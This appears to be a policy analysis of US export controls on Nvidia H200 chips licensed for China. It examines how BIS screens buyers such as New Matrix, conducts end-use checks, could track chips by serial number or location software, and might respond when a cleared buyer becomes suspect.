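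CBS News' *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military* (2026) describes another company for which counting shares works poorly. The partner, in Southeast Asia, is partly owned by the Chinese government and works with four blacklisted Chinese entities. China's government isn't on the Entity List, and doing business with a listed company doesn't give that company a stake in the partner. Those facts therefore wouldn't trigger the affiliates rule, though a reviewer might well find them concerning.

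It is hard to decide how far a control test should reach. Britain's sanctions law has one, and in a 2023 case the English Court of Appeal observed that, read literally, it might mean Vladimir Putin controlled every company in Russia. A similar reading could make the Communist Party the controller of every large company in China. Much of the harm would fall on honest businesses, because cautious exporters often refuse a sale when they can't rule out control.

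Exporters already had serious objections to the simpler test. BIS acknowledged that checking owners takes more time and money than checking names, particularly when a listed company is privately held and publishes little about itself. ArentFox Schiff's lawyers asked how much research BIS expected when nothing about a customer looked suspicious, and how it would decide an application if it couldn't work out the ownership percentages either. They worried that small exporters with no compliance department might have to hire a screening company. Under strict liability, an exporter could take every reasonable precaution and still break the law, which makes these questions more pressing.

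An exporter could seek an official answer by applying for a license and waiting for BIS to return the application with a finding that no license was needed. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) warned that the backlog would often make this impractical. Foreign companies that the rule covers can ask BIS to exempt them, but meanwhile they lose sales because of a shareholder they may not have chosen. The company with two unrelated listed investors, holding 30 and 25 percent, could easily be in that position.

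These are good arguments against making every exporter of every controlled product judge who controls its customers, but they are much weaker for H200s. An H200 exporter has to wait for a license anyway, so it doesn't have to guess what BIS thinks about control, and BIS can look at the whole arrangement before anything ships. A share threshold suits sales that companies must screen by themselves, but the government can use judgment when it reviews each sale.

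BIS therefore didn't need the affiliates rule to investigate New Matrix, and the rule's suspension is a poor excuse for missing the connection to Wise Road. BIS could have required the exporter to submit an ownership chart that ended in named people, list those people's other companies, and explain who was paying for the workshop. Checking the roughly two dozen approved companies this way would have taken a small team a few weeks. An honest start-up could answer most of these questions from its own files. To lie, a front company would have to invent a financial backer and a business plan that fit the registry records, and BIS could then send someone to the address to see whether the workshop existed.

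## Visiting a buyer's premises

BIS has a standard procedure for visiting a foreign company's address, which it calls an end-use check. According to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*, a Commerce Department handbook for exporters, officials may visit the end user, a consignee or any other foreign party to a sale. They could therefore visit a server assembler whatever its role on the license.

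### Before the license and after the shipment

A pre-license check happens while BIS is still considering the application. The officer tries to establish that the company is genuine and would be a reliable recipient. At an assembler, the officer would need to find the workshop and ask who the servers are for.

In a post-shipment verification, the officer checks after delivery that the goods are where they should be and that the company is using them as the license allows. BIS can also run these checks on goods that needed no license.

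Analysts in Washington use shipping records, licensing records and intelligence reports to choose whom to visit. Export control officers, the BIS staff posted at US embassies and consulates, make most of the visits. The officer writes a trip report and recommends one of three ratings, and a supervisor in Washington makes the final decision. The table is based on the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which examined checks related to Russia and Belarus.

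| Rating | What the officer found | What BIS staff should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The company is following the license and the export rules | Nothing |
| Unfavorable | There are signs of a violation, such as diversion | Add the company to an internal watch list and open an investigative lead |
| Unverified | The officer couldn't complete the check, for example because nobody could find the company | Add the company to the watch list and consider it for the Unverified List |

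An officer who found only bare wires at New Matrix's address, as the Times did, would probably have rated the company "unverified". That rating doesn't oblige anyone to open an investigation. It is also more common than the other bad rating, "unfavorable". Of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS rated 94 unverified and 38 unfavorable.

### The Unverified List

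The internal watch list flags a company for closer screening when its name appears on a license application. The public Unverified List names foreign companies that BIS couldn't confirm were genuine. It is milder than the Entity List because exporters can still sell to the companies on it.

An exporter must get a signed statement from the listed company before shipping it goods that need no license. The company must declare the end use and end user, and agree to cooperate with checks on anything it received in the past five years, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. H200s always need a license, so this requirement wouldn't apply to them. Listing New Matrix would mainly have warned Nvidia and given the license reviewers a reason to hesitate.

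After 15 of the 94 unverified checks in the inspector general's Russia audit, BIS never made a watch-list entry, and after another 23 it took more than a year to make one. Eight of the 94 checks led to a place on the Unverified List. In one case, a company supposedly based in Hong Kong didn't answer the request for a visit and had no premises there. The officer recommended putting it on the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it, so the next reviewer might not have learned that the address was empty. Supervisors blamed staff turnover for the missing nomination.

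The other departments that review licenses may not learn what BIS knows about a buyer. *Export Controls* (2025), a review by Congress's Government Accountability Office, found that BIS keeps its reports on how risky particular foreign companies are on a classified site that few Defense and Energy staff can open. Energy officials said they didn't always know that a report existed. Some reviewers had recommended denying a license just to start the formal dispute process, in which BIS has to share more of what it knows. BIS agreed to improve access.

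### How many visits BIS makes

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year ending September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. GAO counted 1,509 in 2023 and 1,033 in 2013.

Only 54 of the 1,840 checks were pre-license checks. BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar year 2025, or roughly 565 for every pre-license check. BIS plainly treats a visit before approval as an exception. This is reasonable for most exports, since many don't justify the cost of a visit, but it means a visit happens only if a reviewer asks for one.

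The latest official figures for China come from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). They include Hong Kong, cover only post-shipment verifications, and count the visits BIS selected, including some it never made.

| Fiscal year | Post-shipment verifications selected in China and Hong Kong |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 |
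| 2021 | 84 |
| 2022 | 62 |
| 2023 | 238 |
| 2024 | 174 |

The 174 checks in 2024 covered about one in every 10,000 exports to China and Hong Kong. BIS objected to a similar comparison in the Russia audit because most US exports are outside its authority or carry little risk. The objection is fair, and the ratio is very weak evidence about AI chips.

The audit found more worrying problems with follow-up. Of the 642 verifications over the five years, 99 were still open in BIS's system, and 23 of those had never taken place. BIS managers learned of the problem from the auditors. In 13 other cases, staff had failed to put Chinese companies with bad results on the watch list. Kessler, the head of BIS, disputed the finding that enforcement was inadequate, arguing that visits are only one part of enforcement, but he accepted both of the inspector general's recommendations.

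### The officers

BIS had 11 export control officers and one analyst abroad in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, and the number has barely changed since. Kamlager-Dove (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33*, a proposal by a Democratic member of the House, gives the figure for 2025 as 11. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that he wanted to go from 12 to 30, Axios (2025) reported. (The 12 may include the analyst.)

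The 12 officers made about 88 percent of the visits in fiscal year 2025. They averaged about 135 visits each, or more than two a week, on top of their work with local companies and governments.

There is no recent official count of BIS inspection officers for China. The advocacy group ARI cited reports that there were just two in a March 2025 letter that it shared with Axios (2025).

David Peters, who runs BIS's enforcement arm, told Congress in February 2026 that its resources were "spread thin", although lawmakers had just provided more money (Peters, 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). The agency seeks another 40 officers abroad in its budget request for fiscal year 2027, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. More officers would help in countries that have none, but those in China would still need Beijing's permission for each visit.

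### What China allows

US officers in China must ask the Chinese commerce ministry to arrange each visit to a company, under an understanding that the two governments reached in 2004. Ministry officials accompany them on the visit. The officers have only 180 days after a shipment to check it, compared with up to five years in other countries.

The ministry can block a visit by doing nothing. A BIS official said in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024) that, before October 2022, the ministry had not allowed a visit in more than two years. BIS had still selected dozens of verifications a year for China and Hong Kong. Most of the completed ones were presumably in Hong Kong.

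Under deadlines BIS set in October 2022, a visit must take place within 60 days of a BIS request, according to JD Supra. If the host government prevents it, BIS begins adding the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days without a visit, BIS can start moving the company to the Entity List, which has much more serious consequences. The company can therefore suffer for a delay it didn't cause, which gives it a strong reason to press its own government to allow the visit.

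The policy seems to have worked, at least at first. Within about two months, the head of BIS noticed a "change in attitude" at the Chinese ministry, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). BIS completed more than 130 checks in China in the first year. BIS also showed that it would carry out its threat by moving every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List.

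It is less clear how well the deadlines work now. At a hearing in February 2026, lawmakers asked Peters about delays in China. He said he had "not yet seen evidence" that China was blocking requests for long periods, but agreed that a year's delay would be unreasonable, the Indian newspaper Lokmat Times reported. The threat may also be weaker during a trade truce, because the US would risk a dispute with China each time it listed a company over a missed visit.

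For a pre-license check, BIS's simpler option is to withhold the license until the visit takes place. The executive order that sets the review deadlines pauses them for such checks, so waiting for a visit doesn't make the review late. Withholding the license works best when Beijing wants the goods. In 2026 Beijing was holding back H200 imports anyway, so it might have been content to let an application wait.

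The Chinese ministry also issues End-User Statements. For many license applications worth more than $50,000, which a handful of H200s would exceed, the exporter must ask the buyer to obtain one. The statement can confirm what the Chinese government has been told about the end user, but it doesn't replace a visit to the workshop, and it needn't cover an assembler that isn't the end user.

Advance notice is the biggest weakness of an official visit. With two weeks' warning, a front company could rent a workshop, borrow some engineers and put its name on the door. The Times reporters didn't need the ministry to arrange their visits, so they may have been more likely to see the premises as they normally were.

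### Whether officials visited New Matrix or Maginfra

No published account mentions an official visit to New Matrix or Maginfra before approval. 彭 and the other summaries of the Times investigation describe only the reporters' visits, and the coverage of the House records mentions no checks of the two companies' premises. The January 2026 rule doesn't require such a visit.

BIS doesn't normally publish individual checks, so whether officers made a pre-license visit is still unknown. The low number of such visits makes one seem unlikely, but that figure is from the year before the H200 applications, which were unusually sensitive. If New Matrix had a workshop elsewhere, officers may also have gone there and never seen its registered address.

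Congress could ask BIS whether anyone visited New Matrix. A law of August 2025 requires BIS to report the date, place and result of end-use checks each year to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one other committee, but only for license applications involving companies on the Entity List or a separate list of military end users. Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025) notes that the leaders of both committees could already request such information about any license.

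### Innocent reasons for an empty office

An empty office shows that a company isn't working at that address at that time. Several ordinary explanations are possible, and each should leave different evidence.

**The company works somewhere else.** Many Chinese companies register at one address, sometimes because a local government offers tax breaks there, and work at another. Such a company should have a lease and electricity bills for its real premises. The bills are especially useful for checking a company that assembles servers. A server with eight H200s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so testing 20 at once can take about 200 kilowatts, far more than a small office would need.

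If the company has moved, it should have an old lease with an end date, and the property managers should have a record of it. New Matrix's property managers had no such record.

**The company hasn't started work.** A start-up waiting for its first chips should still have a business plan, money in the bank, and probably a signed lease or quotes for test equipment. Its customer should be able to confirm the order. BIS could approve such a company on condition that no chips ship until an officer has seen the finished workshop.

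If New Matrix planned to have a contract manufacturer do the assembly, it should be able to show the contract, and officers should visit the manufacturer instead.

Payroll records help test all four explanations. The annual reports that Chinese companies file with the public register commonly include the number of employees enrolled in social insurance. A company with 40 insured employees has them working somewhere, while one with none is either very new or barely operating. The register also flags companies that Chinese regulators can't reach at their registered address. An analyst in Washington could look up both before asking for a visit.

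A front company could forge a lease, but it would have more trouble making the lease, payroll, power contract and factory agree with each other. At the factory, an officer could ask the engineers to explain how they test a server, and check whether they are on New Matrix's payroll. The check could reveal that another company pays them, which the lease wouldn't show.

Even a thorough visit may not show who controls a busy factory, so it doesn't replace the ownership search.

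### How much an empty office should change a reviewer's mind

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 5 in 100 applicants are fronts. Suppose also that an unannounced visitor would find an empty office at 80 percent of fronts and at 10 percent of honest companies. Among 200 applicants:

- 10 are fronts, and 8 of them have empty offices.
- 190 are honest, and 19 of them have empty offices.

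The visitor finds 27 empty offices, 8 of which belong to fronts, so a company with an empty office has about a 30 percent chance of being a front. Fronts are eight times as likely as honest companies to have an empty office, but there are so many more honest companies that they still account for most of the empty offices.

A reviewer who rejected all 27 companies would turn away 19 honest ones, but one who ignored the empty offices would clear 8 of the 10 fronts. Both policies are bad because a few more questions could separate most of the fronts from the honest companies.

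Suppose the reviewer asks the 27 companies for a power contract at a working site, and 15 of the honest companies and one of the fronts can produce it. Of the 11 that can't, 7 (about 64 percent) are fronts. Among the 16 that can, the chance that a company is a front falls to about 6 percent. The reviewer can then approve most of the honest companies, perhaps after a factory visit, and concentrate on the other 11.

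In the same example, advance notice could make a successful visit almost useless as evidence. Without notice, 173 of the 200 companies would have a working office, and only 2 of these, about 1 percent, would be fronts. If notice let fronts prepare so well that only 2 of the 10 had empty offices, 8 of the 179 companies with a working office would be fronts. That is 4.5 percent, barely below the 5 percent the reviewer started with.

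The 30 percent figure depends heavily on how many applicants are fronts, which nobody knows. If 1 in 100 were fronts, the chance that a company with an empty office is one would be about 7 percent, and if 20 in 100 were, it would be about 67 percent. The 30 percent is also not an estimate for New Matrix, which had other warning signs, including its age and its owners' reported connections to Wise Road. Those signs should make a reviewer start from a higher probability than for an ordinary applicant.

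A reviewer who found the empty office before approval should have paused the application and asked for more evidence. The pause would delay an honest company by a few weeks. The same questions are harder to resolve after approval, because the chips may already be on their way.

### What it would cost to visit them all

BIS doesn't publish what it would cost to visit the roughly two dozen cleared companies, but its budget gives a generous upper limit for each visit. Peters told Congress that the enforcement arm received $87 million in fiscal year 2025. Divided among that year's 1,840 end-use checks, that would come to about $47,000 each. The real figure must be far lower, since the money also paid for criminal investigators.

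Even at $47,000 each, 24 visits would cost about $1.1 million. At an assumed price of $20,000 each, the 579,868 Nvidia chips that BIS had approved by May 11 would be worth about $11.6 billion, or roughly ten thousand times the cost of the visits. The government's 25 percent share would be $5,000 a chip, so the sale of about 230 chips would cover all 24 visits. (The money doesn't automatically go to BIS, so Congress would still have to fund them.)

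Officers' time is scarcer than money, but 24 visits would be manageable, since they equal about a seventh of the verifications that BIS selected in China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2024. BIS could start with the assemblers and the little-known companies, because an officer would probably learn little by confirming that a company as well known as Baidu has offices.

The main obstacle is getting Beijing's consent. BIS could make a visit a condition of every H200 license, but honest buyers would depend on a ministry they don't control. BIS could instead require the exporter to pay an independent inspector, much as the January rule requires an independent laboratory to test the chips. The inspector could arrive unannounced and without a ministry official. But after the raid on Mintz Group's Beijing office, willing inspectors might be hard to find.

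## Following the chips after delivery

Nothing had shipped when BIS compiled its summary of H200 approvals in May 2026, so there was nothing for a post-shipment visit to check. By mid-November Nvidia had made its first deliveries to China and then stopped them.

### How many licensed H200s reached mainland China

Tens of thousands of licensed H200s had probably reached mainland China by early November, a small fraction of the 579,868 Nvidia chips that BIS had approved by May. The government has published no total. The figures in news reports seem to conflict mostly because they cover different dates and places.

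The "Approved, not shipped" status in the BIS tables is as of May 11 and doesn't rule out later shipments, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips* (2026). Two months later, on July 14, Jeffrey Kessler testified that "very few" chips had gone. He also called the quantity "trivial", and his answer covered both Hong Kong and the mainland, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

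The first large deliveries became public in August. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in the preceding weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, which cites the Financial Times. For each company, that was about 13 percent of the 75,000 that BIS had approved. By early November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, according to one person quoted by Reuters in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

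The two named deliveries add up to about 20,000 chips. If "several" means three to eight companies, the total is between 30,000 and 80,000.

Nvidia's sales suggest a rough ceiling of around 168,000 chips sold to China over two quarters, assuming a price of $20,000 each. In the quarter ending October 25, it sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products (the H200's generation), or 120,000 chips. In the previous quarter, China-based customers accounted for less than 1 percent of data-center revenue. Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $96.2 billion, so they bought at most about 48,000 chips. A lower price would raise the ceiling, and some of the chips may have gone no further than Hong Kong.

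#### The chips in Hong Kong

The roughly 600,000 H200s that Reuters reported were in Hong Kong still needed Beijing's approval in November. Chinese regulators had been steering buyers to Hong Kong since at least August. They wanted companies to keep most of their licensed chips off the mainland, Tom's Hardware reports, although Hong Kong doesn't have the electricity to run them all.

At $20,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $12 billion, five times Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter, so Nvidia had probably not yet sold most of them. The Financial Times had reported in August that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers, and many of these may be the same chips.

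US chip controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so an exporter needs a license to send H200s there too. Kessler's "very few" included Hong Kong, so most of the stock presumably arrived after he testified. There is no published account of which licenses cover these chips or who has custody of them. They have left the United States without reaching an end user, so someone needs to count the chips in the warehouse as well.

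Three people also told Reuters that small quantities of chips had been moving through intermediaries and indirect routes. It isn't clear whether those chips came from the Hong Kong stock or whether any license covered them.

#### Nvidia's halt

Colette Kress announced on November 17 that Nvidia had stopped these shipments, but she didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

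Kress added that Nvidia's revenue forecast included no such sales. That is weak evidence that none will occur, because in August Nvidia had also assumed no revenue from data-center chips in China, and its largest licensed sales there followed. The statement that shipments had stopped is more significant than the forecast.

#### New Matrix and Maginfra

There is still no known delivery to New Matrix or Maginfra. The August and November reports don't rule one out, because they cover only the companies that ended up with the chips. ByteDance's 10,000 chips would fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, but no report identifies who built them.

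Congress may be able to find out whether Nvidia has shipped anything under a license naming either company. Kessler said in July that Commerce had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). An updated list that included the assemblers would show any such shipments.

### What each check can confirm

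BIS has four main ways to follow a chip after it ships.

| Check | What it can confirm | What it can't confirm | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export filings and license reports | An exporter sent a certain number of chips to a named party | What that party did with them | Filings are compulsory. Any reporting conditions on the H200 licenses are not public |
| Serial-number audit | Particular chips are at a particular site | Who uses them, or where missing ones went | The January 2026 rule doesn't require one |
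| Inspection | The site exists and has the chips that day | What happens after the inspectors leave | In use, but officers in China need Beijing's cooperation |
| Location software | A chip is within a certain distance of a known computer | The building, the owner or the user | Optional for Nvidia's customers. The January rule doesn't require it |

An exporter shipping under a license must cite it in the export filing, so BIS can add up shipments without visiting anyone. Kessler probably relied on these filings when he told Congress that few chips had shipped. But the filings would not reveal the diversion in the example of the assembler that receives a thousand chips, delivers eight hundred and sells the rest, because they would accurately record that the exporter sent a thousand.

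Serial numbers could expose that assembler. Nvidia knows which chips it sent, and the customer can read the numbers on the chips in its racks. If BIS compared the two lists, it would find two hundred chips missing without entering the workshop. This works only if the customer reports its numbers honestly, so BIS would first have to know who New Matrix's customer is.

An auditor can check a random sample of servers instead of every one. If an internet company receives 1,250 servers and sells 25, an auditor who asks to see 150 picked at random from Nvidia's list has about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one missing. This works only if the auditor chooses the servers and someone trustworthy sees them.

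Beijing's 180-day limit for inspecting the chips that ByteDance and Tencent had received by August 19 expires by mid-February 2027. Nobody has reported an inspection of either delivery.

#### How location software works

Location software relies on the speed of light. A computer at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that identifies it. A signal travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, and it has to go there and back, so:

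greatest possible distance = 200 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a company in Malaysia says its Blackwell servers are just across the border from Singapore, and they reply to a computer in Singapore within 2 milliseconds. The servers can be at most 200 kilometers away. They can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. A slow reply would be much weaker evidence of where the servers are, because ordinary networks add delays of their own.

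The method is good at telling one country from another, which is what the government needs for chips that may not enter China. It is much less useful for a licensed H200, which is supposed to be in China. If New Matrix handed a server to a laboratory 20 kilometers across Beijing, the signal's round trip would take 0.2 milliseconds longer, too little to notice among the normal delays.

In December 2025 Nvidia said that it had built such software, which customers could choose to install. The company planned to offer it first for Blackwell chips, which have better security features for this purpose than Hopper chips. None of the reports on the H200 deliveries mentions location software.

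### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make location checks compulsory. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, sponsored the House version with support from both parties. As introduced, the bill would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they could be exported, starting six months after it became law. An exporter would also have to tell BIS if it learned that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been tampered with.

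The bill does not appear to have become law by November 2026. Members of both parties were still calling for chip-tracking requirements that month, according to the Reuters report *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026).

Huizenga had clashed with Kessler over a related problem in July. He read BIS guidance from May as letting Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler replied that a company without a license for its chips should report the violation itself. That approach depends on violators coming forward, whereas the bill would let the government find some of the chips without their help.

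#### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, set out the company's main objection in an August 2025 blog post, arguing that a kill switch or hidden access built into a chip would be a permanent weakness for hackers to exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government plan for encryption hardware with built-in government access. Researchers soon found flaws in it.

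The argument is strong against kill switches, since anyone who stole control of one could shut down hospitals and banks along with smugglers. But the bill as introduced requires location verification, not a kill switch. A chip can sign a reply without giving anyone control of it, and Nvidia has built a version of this itself. Reber's worry does apply to what the government might require later, because the bill requires it to study further security mechanisms and allows it to mandate some of them.

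Nvidia also has a commercial reason to worry about mandatory tracking. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips had backdoors, and Nvidia denied that they did. A US law requiring tracking in every chip would give Beijing another reason to steer Chinese companies toward Huawei. Even foreign customers who follow the export rules might prefer a supplier whose chips didn't send tracking data to an American company.

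For a company like New Matrix, the bill's reporting duty would be more useful than its location checks. If chips went from a licensed workshop to an unlicensed user in the same city, they would probably pass a location check, but an exporter that heard about the transfer would have to tell BIS.

### What later tracing found at Megaspeed and in Shanghai

Most of the restricted Nvidia chips that reporters have traced to China were not sold under a license. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that hundreds of thousands of restricted chips have reached the country without permission. If that is right, more chips have arrived without a license than through all the licensed H200 deliveries so far. This shows how restricted chips tend to be discovered, but it isn't evidence against any approved H200 buyer.

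#### Megaspeed

Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in Singapore in 2023. Nvidia approved it as a customer within four days of its creation, and Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Raw Story's *Nvidia's most powerful banned chips turn up at Chinese site* (2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting.

The government blacklisted Megaspeed in November 2026, 13 months after the Times reported that US officials were examining it, and cited a significant risk that the company was involved in diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and a listing based on risk doesn't prove that it sent chips to China. If it did, the investigation was too slow to stop it, because the company could have shipped many chips in those 13 months.

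#### The Shanghai data center

On November 27, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell hardware at a large Shanghai data center called the Yangtze River Delta Project. Both had listed the equipment as collateral for financing in documents filed with Chinese regulators.

One of the companies, Shanghai Shuoyao, borrowed about $14 million from a Shanghai bank against a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Bloomberg looked up the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and traced it to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker. The other company, Shanghai Kezhan, used a GB200 server to get financing from a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency.

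The serial number is good evidence that Gigabyte built the rack, but it doesn't show who bought the rack, how it got to Shanghai, or whether Gigabyte had any idea it would end up there. Gigabyte's sales records should show who the first buyer was, and US officials could then ask that buyer who bought it next.

The link to Megaspeed is weaker. The Chinese news outlet Caixin says Alice Huang controls the Tokyo firm that owns most of Shanghai Kezhan. But Bloomberg said it had no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent hardware to the site, and common ownership alone doesn't show that it did.

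The Shanghai rack's size wasn't enough to keep it out, although Jensen Huang had once argued that such racks were too big to smuggle. The rack was discovered because its owner wanted a loan and the lender asked for a serial number. None of the four checks, as BIS uses them, contributed to the discovery.

#### Moonshot's disputed contract

Bloomberg also used loan documents to trace 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, another Blackwell product, to the western Chinese city of Qingyang. According to the documents, the Chinese AI company Moonshot agreed in August to rent them for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). Moonshot disputes this and says it has no business relationship with the servers' owner.

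That owner, Lingmeixin, describes itself as a drone distributor. It bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, and the documents don't show where that company got them. Bloomberg couldn't confirm whether anyone had obtained a US license. Nvidia said that the firms involved weren't its customers. That is quite possibly true, and it makes the chips hard to trace, because the drinks company's name would never have appeared in a file that Nvidia or BIS had reason to check.

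### Blacklisted universities and the dispute over military demand

Jensen Huang argued that China's military doesn't rely on Nvidia because it can't risk the US cutting off the supply at any time. John Rizzo made much the same argument after the New Matrix article.

Procurement records are the best public test of it. Universities and government bodies in China publish many of the contracts they award, including some for chips that US rules should keep from them. Baptista reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026. They include these purchases:

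| Buyer | Nvidia chips | Price (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | 2 H200s | 874,700 |
| Shenzhen University | 3 H100s | 769,800 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | 1 H100, in a server | 355,000 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | 4 A100s | 344,000 |
| Beihang University | 4 A800s | 489,000 |
| A public institution in Shenzhen | 6 A100s | 484,800 |

Northwestern Polytechnical and Beihang belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities with close ties to the Chinese military. Northwestern Polytechnical does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites, and has been on the Entity List since 2001.

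CNN found that at least six blacklisted universities had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips in recent years, and that two of them, both known for military ties, had done so in the last few months, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026).

The suppliers are often companies that openly do business with Nvidia. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* found that at least 23 of Nvidia's listed Chinese partners have won bids since 2022 to supply organizations that the US blacklisted for military ties. One customer was a unit of the People's Liberation Army. Not every deal included Nvidia products, but buyers explicitly asked for them in some of the tenders. Such requests are better evidence of demand than purchases, which might only show what the supplier had in stock.

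#### Whether these were licensed chips

Northwestern Polytechnical bought its two H200s in October 2026 for its management school. The seller was a little-known company, Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, and the record doesn't show where it got the chips. Licensed H200s were reaching China by then, so these two could equally have come from an approved buyer or from the unofficial market, where resellers were offering eight-chip H200 servers for more than 6 million yuan.

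The university's cybersecurity school had arranged access to H200s much earlier. In January it awarded two seven-month contracts for access to servers with eight H200s each, to fine-tune AI models and train them by trial and error. No licensed H200 had shipped to China by May, so any chips the school was renting before then can't have come from the new licenses. Either somebody had brought the chips into China without permission, or the servers were abroad and the university could use them without importing the chips.

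Most checks on installed chips don't reveal who is renting them. An inspector can find an H200 with the right serial number in the right building while a blacklisted university uses it over the internet. Only the data center's customer records would show this use. The January rule requires exporters to list certain remote users, but BIS would have to compare that list with the people who log in.

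#### What the records show about military use

The records show that universities close to the military want Nvidia chips and can get them, but not what the chips are for. A management school might want two H200s to analyze survey data, and a university that works on missiles also teaches economics. The contract closest to a military purpose is from April, when an institute at Northwestern Polytechnical paid for computing power equal to at least 24 A100s to run structural and fluid-dynamics simulations. Engineers use such simulations to design missiles, but also airliners and bridges.

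The Entity List applies to the university no matter what the chips are used for. An exporter that knowingly supplied the management school without a license would break the law even if the school had no contact with the military.

The purchases in the table total only 20 chips, including six bought by the two defense universities, while ByteDance received 10,000 in a few weeks. Six chips are too few to train a leading AI model. The true number is surely higher, because China doesn't publish its secret military contracts and buyers can leave chip names out of public ones. C4ADS also found large mixed orders, which make individual chips harder for US regulators to spot, according to its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026).

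Nvidia may be right about dependence. None of these records describes a weapon or command system that would stop working without American chips, and Beijing's limits on H200 imports suggest that it is trying to avoid such reliance.

Huang's argument works best for equipment that an army has to keep supplied through a war, such as the processors inside a missile. It works poorly for research, where the harm critics fear doesn't require lasting dependence on the chips. A laboratory that uses H200s for seven months to train a model or test a wing design keeps the results even if its chip supply is later cut off.

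## What happens when a cleared buyer becomes doubtful

Under US export regulations, BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any license, in whole or in part, without notice. It doesn't have to prove first that a company is a front, so it could have removed New Matrix from any H200 sale on November 7, the day the Times article appeared.

### The government's choices

Revocation is one of several possible responses, which differ mostly in how much evidence they need and how long they take.

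| Response | Legal basis | Evidence needed | Speed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for information | Exporters must keep records for five years and produce them on request. BIS can also issue subpoenas | A reason to ask | Days to weeks | Chips can keep moving meanwhile |
| Add conditions | Power to revise a license | No fixed standard | Days | Somebody has to check that the company obeys them |
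| Suspend or revoke the license | Power to suspend or revoke | No fixed standard | Immediate | Delivered chips stay where they are |
| Temporary denial order | Export regulations | Signs that a violation is imminent | Days. It lasts up to 180 days and is renewable | It cuts the company off from all controlled US goods |
| Entity List | Vote of the End-User Review Committee | Specific and articulable facts | Weeks to more than a year | The owners can set up another company |
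| Enforcement case | Export Control Reform Act | Civil: more likely than not. Criminal: beyond reasonable doubt | Often years | It comes after the harm |

BIS can demand Nvidia's whole file on New Matrix, including any description of a workshop. It has much less power over New Matrix itself, which is in Beijing. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without the Chinese government's approval, so New Matrix would have a legal excuse to refuse. BIS can get around this by suspending the license, so that New Matrix gets no chips until it answers.

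A suspension can also cover only part of a license. If New Matrix was to assemble servers for a large internet company, BIS could remove New Matrix and leave the rest of the license in force. The internet company would then have to find another assembler, which would be inconvenient but manageable.

The Commerce Department has acted quickly on export licenses before. In April 2024 Huawei launched a laptop with an Intel processor, and within a month the department had revoked licenses that let American companies supply Huawei with chips. In May 2025, during a dispute over rare-earth exports, it suspended licenses for engine parts bound for a Chinese airliner, then restored them about five weeks later. Because that suspension came during a trade dispute, Beijing might doubt that a new one was really about an empty office.

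The sensible response to New Matrix would have been to suspend its role for a month and ask for a lease, a power contract, a customer's order and the names of its backers. An honest company could supply most of that. The delay would have done it little harm, because Nvidia stopped shipping licensed H200s to China in mid-November. The halt makes the question of New Matrix's role less urgent, but Nvidia could resume shipping while its licenses are valid.

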